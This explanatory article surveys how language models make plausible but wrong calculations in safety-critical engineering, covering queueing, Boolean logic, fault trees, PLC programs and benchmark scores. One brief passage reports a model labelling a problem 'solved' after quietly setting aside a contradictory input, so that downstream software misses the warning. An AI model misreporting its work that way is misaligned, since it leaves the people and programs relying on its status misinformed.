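# AI in safety-relevant engineering and navigation: the risk of plausible but wrong calculations

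## What is a plausible but wrong answer, and when is it dangerous?

Engineers, pilots and planners now use language models, which are computer systems trained to continue text, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, for calculations. The answers are often right, but some are wrong in a plausible way, meaning that their form, wording and size give a competent reader no obvious reason to doubt them. These answers matter most when the calculation is safety-critical, meaning that an error can kill or injure people or destroy the vehicle or plant.

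### A queue of aircraft

*Aerospace Studies Example*, teaching material from Metropolitan State University of Denver, describes an airport for light aircraft with one runway and one controller. A plane arrives every 15 minutes on average and takes an average of 12 minutes to land and clear the runway. Arrivals follow a Poisson distribution (independent events at a steady average rate), and landing times follow an exponential distribution (many short, a few long). The problem is to find how many planes will be waiting to land, on average, and for how long.

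In hourly terms, planes arrive at a rate of λ = 4 and the runway can serve μ = 5. If traffic ran like clockwork, nobody would ever wait. Random traffic bunches, however, and queueing theory gives the mean number waiting as

λ² / (μ(μ − λ)) = 16 / (5 × 1) = 3.2 planes.

Dividing by the arrival rate gives a mean wait of 0.8 hours, or 48 minutes. ChatGPT answered 4/5 of a plane and 12 minutes.

ChatGPT had divided the arrival rate by the service rate. That ratio, λ/μ, is the utilisation, which is the share of time the runway is busy and also the mean number of planes landing at any moment. So 0.8 is the right answer to a related question. The 12 minutes then follows correctly from Little's law, which states that the mean number of items in a system equals the arrival rate times the mean time each spends there. For the planes on the runway, this gives the landing time, which the question had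 already stated. A reader who checks ChatGPT's two answers against each other will find that they agree.

The two formulas also give increasingly different results as the airport gets busier. At 4.5 arrivals an hour, utilisation rises slightly to 0.9, while the mean queue jumps to 8.1 planes. The queue can grow without limit, but utilisation cannot exceed 1.

By contrast, ChatGPT's answer to the last part of the exercise was wrong but not plausible, at least once someone evaluates it. ChatGPT had to find the probability that an approaching plane finds at least three others already there, which is 0.512. It used the wrong distribution and left its answer as an unfinished expression, which works out at about 0.00005, or once in 20,000 arrivals. Nobody who did the sum would believe that figure for a runway that is busy four-fifths of the time.

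MSU Denver gives neither a date nor a model version for its example, but the collection it comes from, *Generative AI Resources*, links to some of the earliest press coverage of ChatGPT, so the model is almost certainly an old one. Newer models do far better on this sort of question. The eleven that *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) tested on engineering problems scored between 0.91 and 1.00 out of 1 in the group of topics that includes queues. Newer models still make this type of mistake, though. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that stronger models usually apply the right physics but sometimes substitute a familiar textbook result for the one required, or work out a different quantity from the one requested. The answer of 4/5 of a plane fits that description well, although the paper tested models on quantum field theory rather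 than runways.

### How a language model produces an answer

MSU Denver's *Understanding AI* explains that a language model converts the prompt into small units of text called tokens, predicts the next token from probabilities, adds it and repeats. The probabilities come from training on large amounts of text. By default, nothing in this loop checks the result against an outside source. Textbooks on queues print λ/μ near the words "arrival rate" and "service rate", which makes it a likely continuation. That may fully explain ChatGPT's mistake, though nobody can tell from the reply alone.

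Models usually do better when they write out intermediate steps before the answer, because each step becomes part of the text from which the next one continues. Many recent models do this at length before they reply. Mistakes carry forward in the same way, and Sato (2026) points out in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* that one wrong intermediate product can spread to the conclusion. The steps may also look better than they are. In an example from *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), a model added nine numbers one at a time. Each sum it wrote was correct, but it added 48 three times when the list contained it only twice, so it reached 640 instead of 592.

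Tool use means that the model calls a calculator, program or solver instead of working the answer out in text. The model writes a request, the program runs, and its result goes back into the text. This should take care of much of the arithmetic, but Sato notes that errors can still enter when the model doesn't call the tool or mishandles the result. When Gull and colleagues offered a Python interpreter, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 called it on 66% of the problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on 18%, and neither model's accuracy changed much. A calculator would not have helped in the planes example, because it would also give 0.8 for 4 divided by 5.

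### AND, OR, NOT and the truth table

Many safety rules, such as those for interlocks and alarms, take true or false inputs and produce a single true or false output rather than a number. Such a rule is a Boolean function, and any Boolean function can be built from the three operators AND, OR and NOT. A AND B is true only when both are true. A OR B is true when at least one is true, including when both are, a case that "or" often excludes in everyday English. NOT A is true when A is false.

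A truth table lists the output for every combination of inputs. Each extra input doubles its length, so three inputs need eight rows and twenty need more than a million.

For example, a factory press might be allowed to close only if its guard is shut (G) and the operator is working either the hand button (H) or the foot pedal (F). The rule is G AND (H OR F). Moving the brackets gives (G AND H) OR F. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the two rules compare as follows.

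| G | H | F | G AND (H OR F) | (G AND H) OR F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two rules agree in six of the eight rows, including all four in which the guard is shut. In the other two, the guard is open and someone has a foot on the pedal, and the second rule closes the press. A technician who tested the machine only in normal use would find nothing wrong with it.

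### The classes of error

Researchers who test models tend to write their own lists of possible errors, and these lists only partly overlap. Six classes cover most of the errors in safety-relevant work.

- Calculation slip: a wrong arithmetic or algebraic step inside a sound method. In a test by Sato, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave 127 × 82 as 10314; the product is 10414.
- Conceptual error: the wrong formula, law or assumption, even if the arithmetic is right, as with the 4/5 of a plane.
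- Wrong unit or sign: a model puts a length in metres into a formula written for ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre).
- Wrong logic: GPT-5.2 also answered Sato that the string 11000 contains an odd number of 1s.
- Invented datum: a reply supplies a yield strength for an alloy that no handbook lists.
- Answer to an impossible problem: Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, describe Anthropic's Opus 4.8 returning numbers for states that cannot exist, such as a leftover bending moment in a beam loaded past collapse.

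These types of error can overlap. MSU Denver's expert attributes the queue answer of 4/5 to the wrong formula, but it could also count as a misread question. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) treats misread questions as a separate category and gives the example of a model that computes an area when the question asks for a perimeter. Either way, the model used a valid formula in the wrong place, which seems to be common. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted several hundred errors in mathematical reasoning and counted 19 misremembered theorems or formulas, against 77 cases in which a model applied an inappropriate theorem. Looking up the formula in a handbook confirms that it exists, but this is of little help if the problem requires a different one.

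One mistake can also hide another. Gull and colleagues print a reply in which Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, had to calculate the viscosity of sulphur hexafluoride gas from a formula supplied in the question. The formula takes the molar mass in grams per mole and the molecular diameter in ångströms. The model's figures show that it converted both to SI units, kilograms and metres, which is almost always good practice but doesn't work with this formula's constant. Its final division should then have come to about 6.8 × 10¹³ pascal-seconds, which would make the gas more viscous than pitch, and any engineer would have noticed the error. But the model wrote the result as 6.762 × 10⁻⁵, which is plausible for a gas but about three times the correct value of 2.139 × 10⁻⁵.

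When a wrong answer contains several kinds of error, the experts who reviewed answers for Gull and colleagues label it by the most fundamental one, in the order invented content, setup, formula, unit, sign, calculation. By that rule, the viscosity answer is a unit error, although an incorrect division made it look harmless.

Chatbots may invent data less often in calculations than their reputation suggests. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), a test of everyday calculations, found that hallucinations (invented content) and refusals made up at most 1% of errors. It attributes this to each problem having a single verifiable answer, which left little room for invention. An engineer who asks for the load limit of a particular bracket without supplying a data sheet leaves much more room, so the low figure probably does not apply to such questions.

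### Who or what receives the answer

Some models advise a person. Aerospace America describes ChatATC, a research model trained on 86,842 text files about past ground delay programmes, in which air traffic managers hold flights on the ground. A manager could ask it what happened in similar circumstances and then write the detailed plan. One of the project's leaders cautions that ChatATC sometimes gives wrong answers, but these can affect aircraft only if a trained person acts on them.

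When the output goes straight into other software, the same reply can have a different effect. One of Yang and Wang's impossible problems concerns a beam resting on a bed that can push it up but cannot pull it down. Under the given loads, the left end must lift by 3.49 mm, but the problem states that a gauge there reads 2.84 mm downward. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 both pointed out the contradiction. GPT-6 Astra returned the status "cannot solve", while Fable 5.1 set the gauge reading aside, solved the corrected problem and returned "solved". Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, accepted the gauge reading and based its whole answer on it.

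An engineer who reads Fable 5.1's reply sees a clear warning in the text, but a program that reads only the status field misses it and gets "solved", as it does from Haiku 4.5.

A model that runs inside a vehicle's operating system, where its output directly controls steering or braking, raises further questions about real-time control and the certification of onboard equipment. Those questions are a separate subject from answers that an engineer or an engineering program uses.

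### Three conditions for harm

A wrong answer does harm only if nobody catches it and something safety-critical depends on it. The queue example meets neither condition, because an expert caught the error and no aircraft over Atlanta depended on the answer.

Because all three must hold, neglecting one can cancel an improvement in another. Suppose a hypothetical office runs 1,000 safety-critical calculations a year through a model that gets 2% of them wrong, and its reviewers catch nine errors in ten. Two wrong answers a year get through. A better model halves the error rate to 1%, but if the reviewers feel reassured and catch only eight errors in ten, two a year still get through. A lower error rate improves safety only if the checking holds up, and there are reasons to expect that it will not.

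The third condition also depends on the size and direction of the error. Most engineering margins would cover GPT-5.2's error in 127 × 82, which makes the product about 1% too small. But if a waiting time were given as 12 minutes instead of 48, a pilot who carried fuel for a 12-minute hold and met the average queue would be 36 minutes short of fuel. If the error had made the waiting time too long, the pilot would only have carried too much fuel.

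*TPS-CalcBench* (Zheng, Qiao and Huang, 2026) describes a case where all three conditions could easily coincide, the design of a hypersonic vehicle's heat shield. To estimate the heating at the nose, an engineer must identify the flow regime, choose the right condition at the wall, correct for chemical reactions in the hot gas, keep the units consistent through an expression with seven parameters, and judge whether the result is physically reasonable. A mistake at any of these steps can still produce a plausible number. Engineers use such estimates in preliminary design, without simulation, so there may be no second figure to check the first against, and the error can pass into the design margin unnoticed. Zheng and colleagues therefore consider a model that gives a plausible but unjustified number more dangerous than one that refuses to answer. A refusal may delay the work, but the engineer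 at least knows that the number is missing.

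## How do models fail at Boolean logic and other small exact tasks?

GPT-5.2's mistakes on 127 × 82 and 11000 both came from a search for the smallest problem that the model gets wrong. Most tests draw a sample of problems and report the share that a model answers correctly. Sato instead goes through every problem of size 1, then every problem of size 2, and so on until the first mistake. The largest size with no mistakes is the zero-error horizon:

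ZEH = max{n : the model answers every instance of size at most n correctly}.

### GPT-5.2's horizon on four tasks

| Task | Measure of size | Horizon | First failure | Correct answer | GPT-5.2's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | larger of the two numbers | 126 | 127 × 82 | 10414 | 10314 |
| Parity: is the number of 1s even or odd? | digits in the string | 4 | 11000 | even | odd |
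| Brackets: does each one have a partner? | characters in the string | 10 | an 11-character string | no | yes |
| Graph colouring | nodes in the graph | 4 | five nodes, four links | 2 colours | 3 colours |

The last three rows show failures on very small problems. Parity is a Boolean function, and with five inputs its whole truth table has 32 rows. The bracket string has an odd number of characters, so counting them would have been enough to show that at least one bracket lacks a partner. The graph-colouring task is to find the fewest colours that keep any two linked nodes from sharing one. In the failed graph, node 1 is linked to nodes 2, 4 and 5, and node 2 is also linked to node 3. Two colours are enough, with red for nodes 1 and 3 and blue for the rest.

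Sato allowed no tools and used one fixed prompt per task, which told the model to give only the answer. These conditions are harsh because the model could not write out its steps first. But the bracket failure also appeared when Sato gave the string to GPT-5.2-Thinking, which reasons before it replies, through the web interface on 22 January 2026. The replies varied between attempts, and the model often called the string balanced. Sato gives no failure rate for these attempts.

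Tokens may be part of the reason. *Failure by Interference* (2025) tested whether older and smaller models could finish a line of code with the right number of closing brackets. Every model in the study receives up to four closing brackets in a row as a single token, and longer runs as several tokens, so it never gets separate characters to count. All the models were perfect when the line needed one or two brackets. Most did badly at three and four, and every version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, failed every time at four. The study predates GPT-5.2, so applying this explanation to the newer model is only a guess.

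### What the horizon adds to an accuracy figure

Sato also tested Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, on every product up to 99 × 99. The two largest models both got 98.6% right, but their horizons were 33 and 42. The 3-billion-parameter model was more accurate than the 1.5-billion one (79.3% against 75.9%) but had a shorter horizon (15 against 20). An engineer who knows only that a model is 98.6% accurate can't tell whether it makes its mistakes on large products or small ones.

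A single mistake sets the horizon, so a model with a horizon of 4 for parity may still get 31 of 32 answers right at length 5. The horizon also depends on how the prompt is worded. Across five wordings of the same multiplication task, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had horizons from 26 to 43. Sato recommends trying several prompts in safety-critical work and using the lowest result, and warns that even a problem inside the horizon may go wrong in another context. The horizon is therefore more useful for warning about larger problems than for guaranteeing correct answers to smaller ones.

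The multiplication errors are also hard to spot. Sato found that 58% of the smallest Qwen2.5 model's wrong products, and 90% of the largest model's, were off by a multiple of ten up to 100, which leaves the last digit correct. GPT-5.2 made the same kind of error on 127 × 82, answering 10314 instead of 10414. Someone who checks the last digit (7 × 2 ends in 4) and makes a rough estimate (130 × 80 = 10,400) will accept either answer.

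In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found near misses in newer small models too. They tested five open models, without tools, on 16,991 multiplications of up to three digits by four. The best model got 60.8% right. Another, Qwen3.5-2B, got 56.4% right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. Few engineers would choose such small models for a calculation, but the result suggests that a model can estimate the size of an answer well and still get the digits wrong.

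### Doesn't a calculator solve this?

A calculator largely solves the problem for multiplication. Sato accepts that a model with one may have an infinite horizon, meaning it makes no errors at any problem size, but gives several reasons to test models without one. A model may skip the calculator when the numbers are small or when it is trying to limit its tool calls, and other researchers have measured a sharp rise in models' uncertainty just after a tool returns its output. Systems without tools are also simpler to maintain, so people will keep building them.

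OpenAI has since released newer models, but there appears to be no published retest of them on Sato's four tasks. They may well get 11000 and 127 × 82 right. Their horizons would then be larger and take longer to find, because each extra digit doubles the number of strings to test.

The argument that models can use a calculator is much weaker for logic, because a tool can evaluate a Boolean formula only after someone has written it. If the model turns a sentence about a machine into the wrong formula, evaluating that formula correctly won't fix the mistake.

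### From a description to a fault tree

Safety engineers do this kind of translation when they draw a fault tree. The tree starts from an unwanted event, such as the loss of cabin air, and works down through AND and OR gates to the component failures that cause it.

AND and OR gates in a fault tree are easy to swap, because a system description usually explains what has to work, while the tree shows what has to fail. *Structured Reasoning for Fault Tree Generation through Schema-Guided Decomposition* (Kim, Souza and colleagues, 2026), a paper on nuclear safety analysis from Idaho National Laboratory, explains how to convert one to the other. If coolant must flow through several components in a row, the failure of any one stops the flow, so the gate is OR. If either of two cooling trains is enough on its own, the function fails only when both do, so the gate is AND. In Boolean terms, NOT (A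 AND B) is the same as (NOT A) OR (NOT B), so when a description says that both components must work, the fault tree needs an OR gate.

Clegg, Habli and McDermid (2024), in *Using GPT-4 to Generate Failure Logic*, describe a model that made this mistake. At the University of York, they built FLAGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 with added instructions for failure analysis. They gave it short descriptions of four systems (a gas leak response, a tank overfill protection, an aircraft's wheel brakes and a cabin air supply) and ran each description 15 to 20 times.

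The description stated that the cabin air supply needed both of its air-conditioning packs to work. FLAGPT always joined the packs' failures with an AND gate, as if the cabin would lose its air only when both failed, even though its written analysis correctly explained that the system needed both. The researchers then used GPT-4 to generate several similar descriptions, and FLAGPT got none of them right. It made these errors even though the team had told it how to analyse redundancy, common causes and subtle cases of failure logic, according to the University of York's *Using Large Language Models for Failure Logic Analysis*.

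FLAGPT made the opposite mistake with the gas leak system. The system has two gas sensors, and detection fails only if both sensors fail, but FLAGPT always put their failures under an OR gate.

### Invented redundancy and hidden redundancy

Clegg (2024) points out in *why was FLAGPT making errors and should we blame the underlying mode?* that a wrong AND can make engineers believe in a redundancy that doesn't exist, while a wrong OR makes the system look much less robust than it was designed to be.

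Suppose that each of two units fails with probability 0.001 on a given flight, and that the failures are independent. Then

AND: 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

OR: 1 − 0.999 × 0.999 = 0.001999.

With FLAGPT's AND gate, an engineer would expect the two packs to fall short of the cabin's needs on one flight in a million. The true figure is one in 500, about 2,000 times as high.

A wrong OR gate overstates the probability of failure, which costs only money if the engineer uses the tree to judge a finished design. But if the engineer uses the same tree to compare designs, the error can make a less safe design look safer. Under the OR gate, each gas sensor counts as another possible cause of failure, so removing one appears to halve the probability of failure, from 0.001999 to 0.001. The probability actually rises from 0.000001 to 0.001.

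An AND gate gives an accurate probability only if the units fail independently. Suppose two units each fail with probability 0.001, and one in twenty of each unit's failures comes from something they share, such as a power supply. The shared cause makes both fail with probability 0.00005. Including separate failures raises this to about 0.000051, which is 51 times the figure for independent units. The probability that at least one unit fails barely changes, at about 0.00195. A fault tree that omits a modest common cause can therefore understate the risk of a redundant system many times over, even if every gate is correct.

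FLAGPT's corrected tree for the cabin air supply shows how this can happen. The tree includes two air cycle machines, which take air from the engines. It lists a failure of engine 1's air supply under both machines, but with two different labels. Software that treated the labels as two independent events would multiply their probabilities. If that failure had a probability of 0.001 and was enough to stop both machines, the software would count it as 0.000001. Clegg and colleagues used their trees only as drawings to check for errors, so they did no such calculation. But Kim, Souza and colleagues list inconsistent names for the same component among the known problems of fault trees that a model writes directly, and such names can make a calculated probability wrong.

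York's researchers still found FLAGPT useful. They usually needed five to ten attempts to correct an analysis and might then finish it by hand, but Clegg estimates that working without it would take three to seven times as long. The corrections depended on someone who already knew how the system worked. For instance, FLAGPT never included the emergency brake in its tree for the wheel brakes. An analyst who knew the aircraft could ask for it, but with a new design, anyone checking the tree might not notice the omission.

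### Fault trees after GPT-4

GPT-4 is old, and newer models may handle "both" correctly. Later research doesn't settle whether they do, partly because much of it doesn't rely on the model for the logic gates.

Shentu and Trapp (2025) want the analyst to lead the analysis, with a model that only suggests further causes for an existing tree. They planned to apply this to a car's lane-keeping system. At Idaho National Laboratory, a model extracts functions, systems, components and their arrangement from a description into a structured list. An analyst reviews the list, and conversion rules then turn it into a tree. A mistake about redundancy is still possible, but it would appear in a list entry that the analyst is supposed to read.

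The Idaho team also proposes scoring such trees by comparing their minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the top event, because two analysts can draw different trees with the same meaning. In the air-conditioning example, the correct tree has two cut sets with one pack in each, while FLAGPT's has a single cut set that contains both packs. Comparing the cut sets would expose this mistake even if the two diagrams looked similar.

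*JFTA-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on a different task. The model receives a finished fault tree in text form, with 140 nodes on average, and has to find the faults by questioning a simulated user. The user gives vague answers and at some point corrects an earlier statement. The model passes a case only if it finds every fault. Over 3,130 cases, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, passing 53.76%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 led the open models with 41.40%. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to poor planning, so the results are better evidence of how models handle long fault-finding conversations than of whether they can tell AND from OR.

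Models do no better on a related task, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through a plant's design and asks what would happen if, say, a flow stopped or a pressure rose. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) found that only 19% to 37% of the scenarios models wrote were semantically valid.

### Interlocks and controller programs

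There seem to be few or no published error rates for current models on Boolean simplification, which means reducing a formula to a shorter one with the same truth table. The evidence is better for programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the industrial controllers that run interlocks. A PLC repeats a cycle called a scan, in which it reads its inputs, runs its program and updates its outputs.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, gave eight models 301 programming tasks for such controllers. The models worked either directly or within one of three workflows that add steps such as planning and repair. The researchers ran each program and a hidden reference program on the same inputs and compared their outputs after every scan. A program compiles if the software that translates it for the machine accepts it. Of the 9,632 resulting programs, 84% compiled but only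 72% behaved correctly. When the strongest model, GPT-5.5, worked directly, 97% of its programs compiled and 84% behaved correctly.

One failure involved a four-bit shift register, a standard digital circuit that holds four values and moves each one place along on each signal. The last value drops out and a new one enters at the front. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote a program that updated the first place before the second, so the second, third and fourth places all copied the new value instead of the old ones.

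| Scan | Command | Correct output | GPT-4o's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | set all to 1 | 1111 | 1111 |
| 12 | shift in a 0 | 0111 | 0000 |
| 13 | hold | 0111 | 0000 |
| 14 | reset all to 0 | 0000 | 0000 |

Each assignment in the program is reasonable on its own, and only their order is wrong. The program would pass a test that checked only the outputs after scan 14. Chen and colleagues examined 157 programs that compiled and ran but misbehaved, and comparing only the final outputs would have missed 98 of them. Checking every fifth scan would still have missed 34.

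The largest group of errors, 27%, concerned when and how the program updated its outputs. Arithmetic and boundary errors made up 22%, and errors of timing or calling order 16%. Another 10% involved resets and priorities, such as which of two conflicting commands should take precedence. When the models worked directly, the share of correct programs fell from 87% on tasks whose reference program had at most 20 lines to 49% on tasks whose reference program had more than 80.

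A controller also has to deal with machinery that takes time to respond. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connected the programs to a simulated plant, so that each output changed the state of the machines, which changed the next inputs. In one example, a gripper must take hold of a workpiece before a lift rises. The program gives the commands in the right order, closing the gripper, waiting for a fixed time and then starting the lift, but it never checks that the gripper has hold of the workpiece. If the gripper is slow, though still within its specified range, the lift goes up without the workpiece.

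The benchmark has 100 tasks, which are varied by starting state and response time to make 473 cases. GPT-5.5 completed 84% of the easy cases, 84% of the medium cases, and 25% of the hard cases, in which independent jobs share equipment. Kim and colleagues count safety violations separately because a program can finish its job and still break a rule on the way, for example by moving a machine without its interlock.

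| Model | Motion control: completed | Motion control: safety violation | Material handling: completed | Material handling: safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16% | 65% | 28% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 63% | 22% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 75% | 17% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 73% | 4% | 53% |

The violation rates cover only programs that ran. On the easy cases, none of these four models broke a safety rule in more than 3% of runs. The sharp drop suggests that the models struggle less with single AND and OR conditions than with the number of conditions that must hold at once. Hard motion tasks average 128 input and output signals, compared with nine for easy ones.

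These figures probably overstate how often a bad program would reach a factory. Each model had one attempt per program and could not test or revise it, whereas an engineer would normally do both. Kim and colleagues did not compare the simulated plant with physical measurements, so it may also differ from real equipment. However, they tried four workflows that add planning, checking and repair to GPT-5.5, and none consistently improved its results.

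For small interlocks, formal verification software can check every possible state. *A Benchmark Suite and Ground-Truth Methodology for Formal Verification of IEC 61131-3* (Dantas, 2026) reports that two unrelated checkers agreed on all 24 versions of an interlock. But such software needs written rules to check against, and one workflow that Kim and colleagues tested generated the rules along with the program. The program had to pass a workpiece to a receiver, which could confirm that it had the workpiece only after the machine let go. The program waited for that confirmation before letting go, so nothing moved. The generated rules required the same impossible order, and the program passed its checks.

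## How accurate are models at engineering calculations?

Models do much better on textbook engineering calculations than on complicated controller programs. The most detailed test is *EngTrace*, the benchmark that produced the sulphur hexafluoride example. Its October 2026 version has 150 problem templates, 30 for each of five branches of engineering (chemical, civil, electrical, industrial and mechanical). Gull and colleagues generated 15 instances from each template, varying the numbers and sometimes the setup. Eleven models attempted each of the 2,250 instances once, without tools.

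### How a template generates a problem

A template is a short Python program that picks the numbers, writes the question and works out the solution. In an example from Gull and colleagues, the problem is to find how big a continuous stirred-tank reactor must be to convert a given share of a chemical. The chemical flows steadily into a well-mixed tank, reacts there, and flows out at the same rate.

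Suppose the program picks a feed of 10 litres a minute with 2 moles of the chemical per litre, a reaction rate of 0.25 per minute times the concentration, and a target conversion of 80%. It then computes:

- the amount entering: 10 × 2 = 20 moles per minute
- the concentration left in the tank: 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4 moles per litre
- the reaction rate: 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 moles per litre per minute
- the volume: 20 × 0.8 / 0.1 = 160 litres.

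A model that used the feed's concentration instead of the tank's would get 32 litres, which is also a reasonable size for a small reactor. But the program has stored the value 0.4, so a grader can see both that the answer is wrong and which step caused the error. Gull and colleagues call these stored values milestones.

In 92 of the 150 templates, the line of reasoning changes between instances as well as the numbers. One template asks for the mean time until a group of pumps fails. If three pumps are in series, the first failure stops the station, so the solver adds the failure rates. Rates of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 failures per 1,000 hours add up to 1.5, which gives a mean of 667 hours. Another instance might have two pumps in parallel that last 2,000 hours each on average. The first failure then comes after 1,000 hours on average, and the remaining pump lasts another 2,000, for a total of 3,000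 hours. A model that mistook these two pumps for a series pair would answer 1,000 hours.

An error in a template would affect all 15 of its instances, so three experts in each branch solved one instance of every template by hand before seeing the solution. At least one expert rejected 22 templates in the first round, and the team revised them until all three approved. *EngChain*, an earlier edition with 90 templates, used a model as the first reviewer, and only five of its templates needed correction by a person. The experts' stricter review suggests that the new version's answers are more trustworthy.

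### The scores

A correct answer scores 1, a partly correct one 0.5, and a wrong or missing one 0. The last column shows how many of a model's correct answers an automatic check flagged for containing a written calculation whose result didn't follow from its own numbers.

| Model | Maker | Average score | Templates solved on all 15 instances | Correct answers with flagged arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
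| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 0.988 | 90% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 0.987 | 87% | 14.3% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 0.980 | 83% | 0.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai | 0.972 | 85% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | OpenAI | 0.969 | 72% | 7.5% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | Meta | 0.969 | 81% | 5.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 0.950 | 81% | 1.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Google | 0.942 | 73% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Google | 0.917 | 69% | 6.9% |
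| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 0.899 | 51% | 23.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 0.808 | 31% | 14.7% |

Most accepted answers are within 0.2% of the correct value. The grader ignores plus and minus signs and accepts an answer that is off by a factor of 1,000, in case the model used kilonewtons instead of newtons. Either mistake could be serious in engineering, but no model's score moved by more than 0.008 when Gull and colleagues marked the answers again with stricter rules for signs and units, along with a few other changes.

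The best models made few outright errors. The top five lost 231 points over 11,250 answers, with 71 lost to missing answers, 34 to partly correct ones, and 126 to wrong ones. But 38 of the wrong answers were within 0.2% of the correct value and failed only because the question prescribed exact digits. That leaves at most 88 substantially wrong answers, or about one in 130. A larger model, GPT-5.4, scored 0.997 on a sample of 450 instances when it reasoned before answering.

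The average score also counts missing answers as wrong. GLM-5.3 ranked seventh because it reached its output limit on 99 instances and returned nothing. It would rank first if only readable answers counted.

An average can also hide a weak subject. The weakest model, gpt-oss-20b, scored 0.808 overall, with 0.95 on reaction kinetics and 0.51 on geotechnical engineering, which deals with soil and foundations. A civil engineer would learn little from the overall score, although the exact gap between subjects is uncertain because each has only about ten templates.

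### What a correct answer proves

An engineer who is deciding whether to trust a model might try it on a problem with a known answer. One success proves little, because a model that is wrong one time in five will pass such a trial four times in five. Fifteen successes in a row are better evidence, but a model with an error rate of 18% would still manage that about one time in twenty:

0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05.

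By the same standard, it takes 299 consecutive correct answers to show that the error rate is below 1%, assuming errors are independent.

They probably aren't. If a model answered each instance correctly with probability 0.98, independently of the others, it would solve all 15 instances of a template with probability

0.98¹⁵ ≈ 0.74.

Kimi K3 had an average score of 0.980 and solved 83% of the templates on every instance. If its errors were spread evenly across templates, it would be expected to solve only about 74% of them on every instance, so the errors seem to cluster in certain kinds of problem. The 74% is approximate because it treats the average score as the share of fully correct answers. Some answers earn half credit, so the actual share is lower, which would make the expected figure lower and the gap larger.

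Kimi K3 lost about 45 points, all of them in 25 of the 150 templates, so its average score on those 25 was about 0.88. An engineer who tried it once on one of these problems would probably get the right answer. They might then use it for the same type of calculation all year, at an error rate closer to 12% than to its 2% average across all templates.

Two models with the same average score can also differ in how their errors are spread across templates. GPT-5.4 mini and Muse Glimmer both averaged 0.969, but the share of templates solved correctly every time was 72% for GPT-5.4 mini and 81% for Muse Glimmer.

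Most of these failures were intermittent. Each model failed all 15 instances of at most five templates. In 58 templates, every instance follows the same derivation and only details such as the numbers or the material change. The top five models still solved some instances but not others in 7% to 34% of these templates. This makes weaknesses hard to find, since a model that has just solved a problem may fail it when the numbers change.

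### Mistakes in the working

The check flagged arithmetic in 23.2% of Qwen3-235B's correct answers. It would flag, for example, a response that gives 0.92979 to the power of two-thirds as 0.95300 instead of 0.95263. An expert examined 189 flags and confirmed 171. A model's rate depends partly on how much working it writes out. The check could read about ten calculations per answer from Qwen3-235B and about three from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It also misses many flawed steps, so correct answers probably contain more mistakes than the table shows.

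A small error may disappear when the model rounds its final answer. It can still matter if an engineer takes an intermediate value from the working, such as a reaction rate, and uses it in another calculation. Because the final answer is correct, the engineer has no reason to doubt the intermediate value.

Wrong answers also contain a lot of correct working. The four lowest-scoring models stated 46% to 59% of the milestones in their wrong answers. Of Claude Sonnet 5's 20 wrong answers that had milestones to compare, 11 stated all of them. Some of these were near misses, because the grading tolerance is 0.5% for milestones but usually tighter for final answers. Even so, someone who reads the working from the top may find several correct steps before the first mistake, and may not have time to read that far.

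### Slips and conceptual errors

Three experts read each of 137 wrong answers from four models and chose the most fundamental error in each. The table shows the majority's choices.

| Error | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemma 4 26B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 12 | 29 | 28 | 18 |
| Formula or principle | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Setup or assumption | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Sign or direction | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
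| Invented content | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| No error | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Calculation slips account for 87 of the 137. This is fairly good news, because a second calculation with the same formula can catch a slip, though it would repeat a conceptual error. But the share of conceptual errors grows with difficulty. Invented content, wrong setups and wrong formulas together made up 8% of the experts' verdicts on easy problems, 33% on intermediate ones and 34% on advanced ones.

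The sample may also overstate how common slips are in current use. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 26B answered these questions without reasoning, their default setting. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 mini's average over the whole test rose from 0.852 to 0.969 and Gemma's from 0.872 to 0.942. Reasoning probably removes many of the slips, so conceptual errors would make up a larger share of the remaining mistakes.

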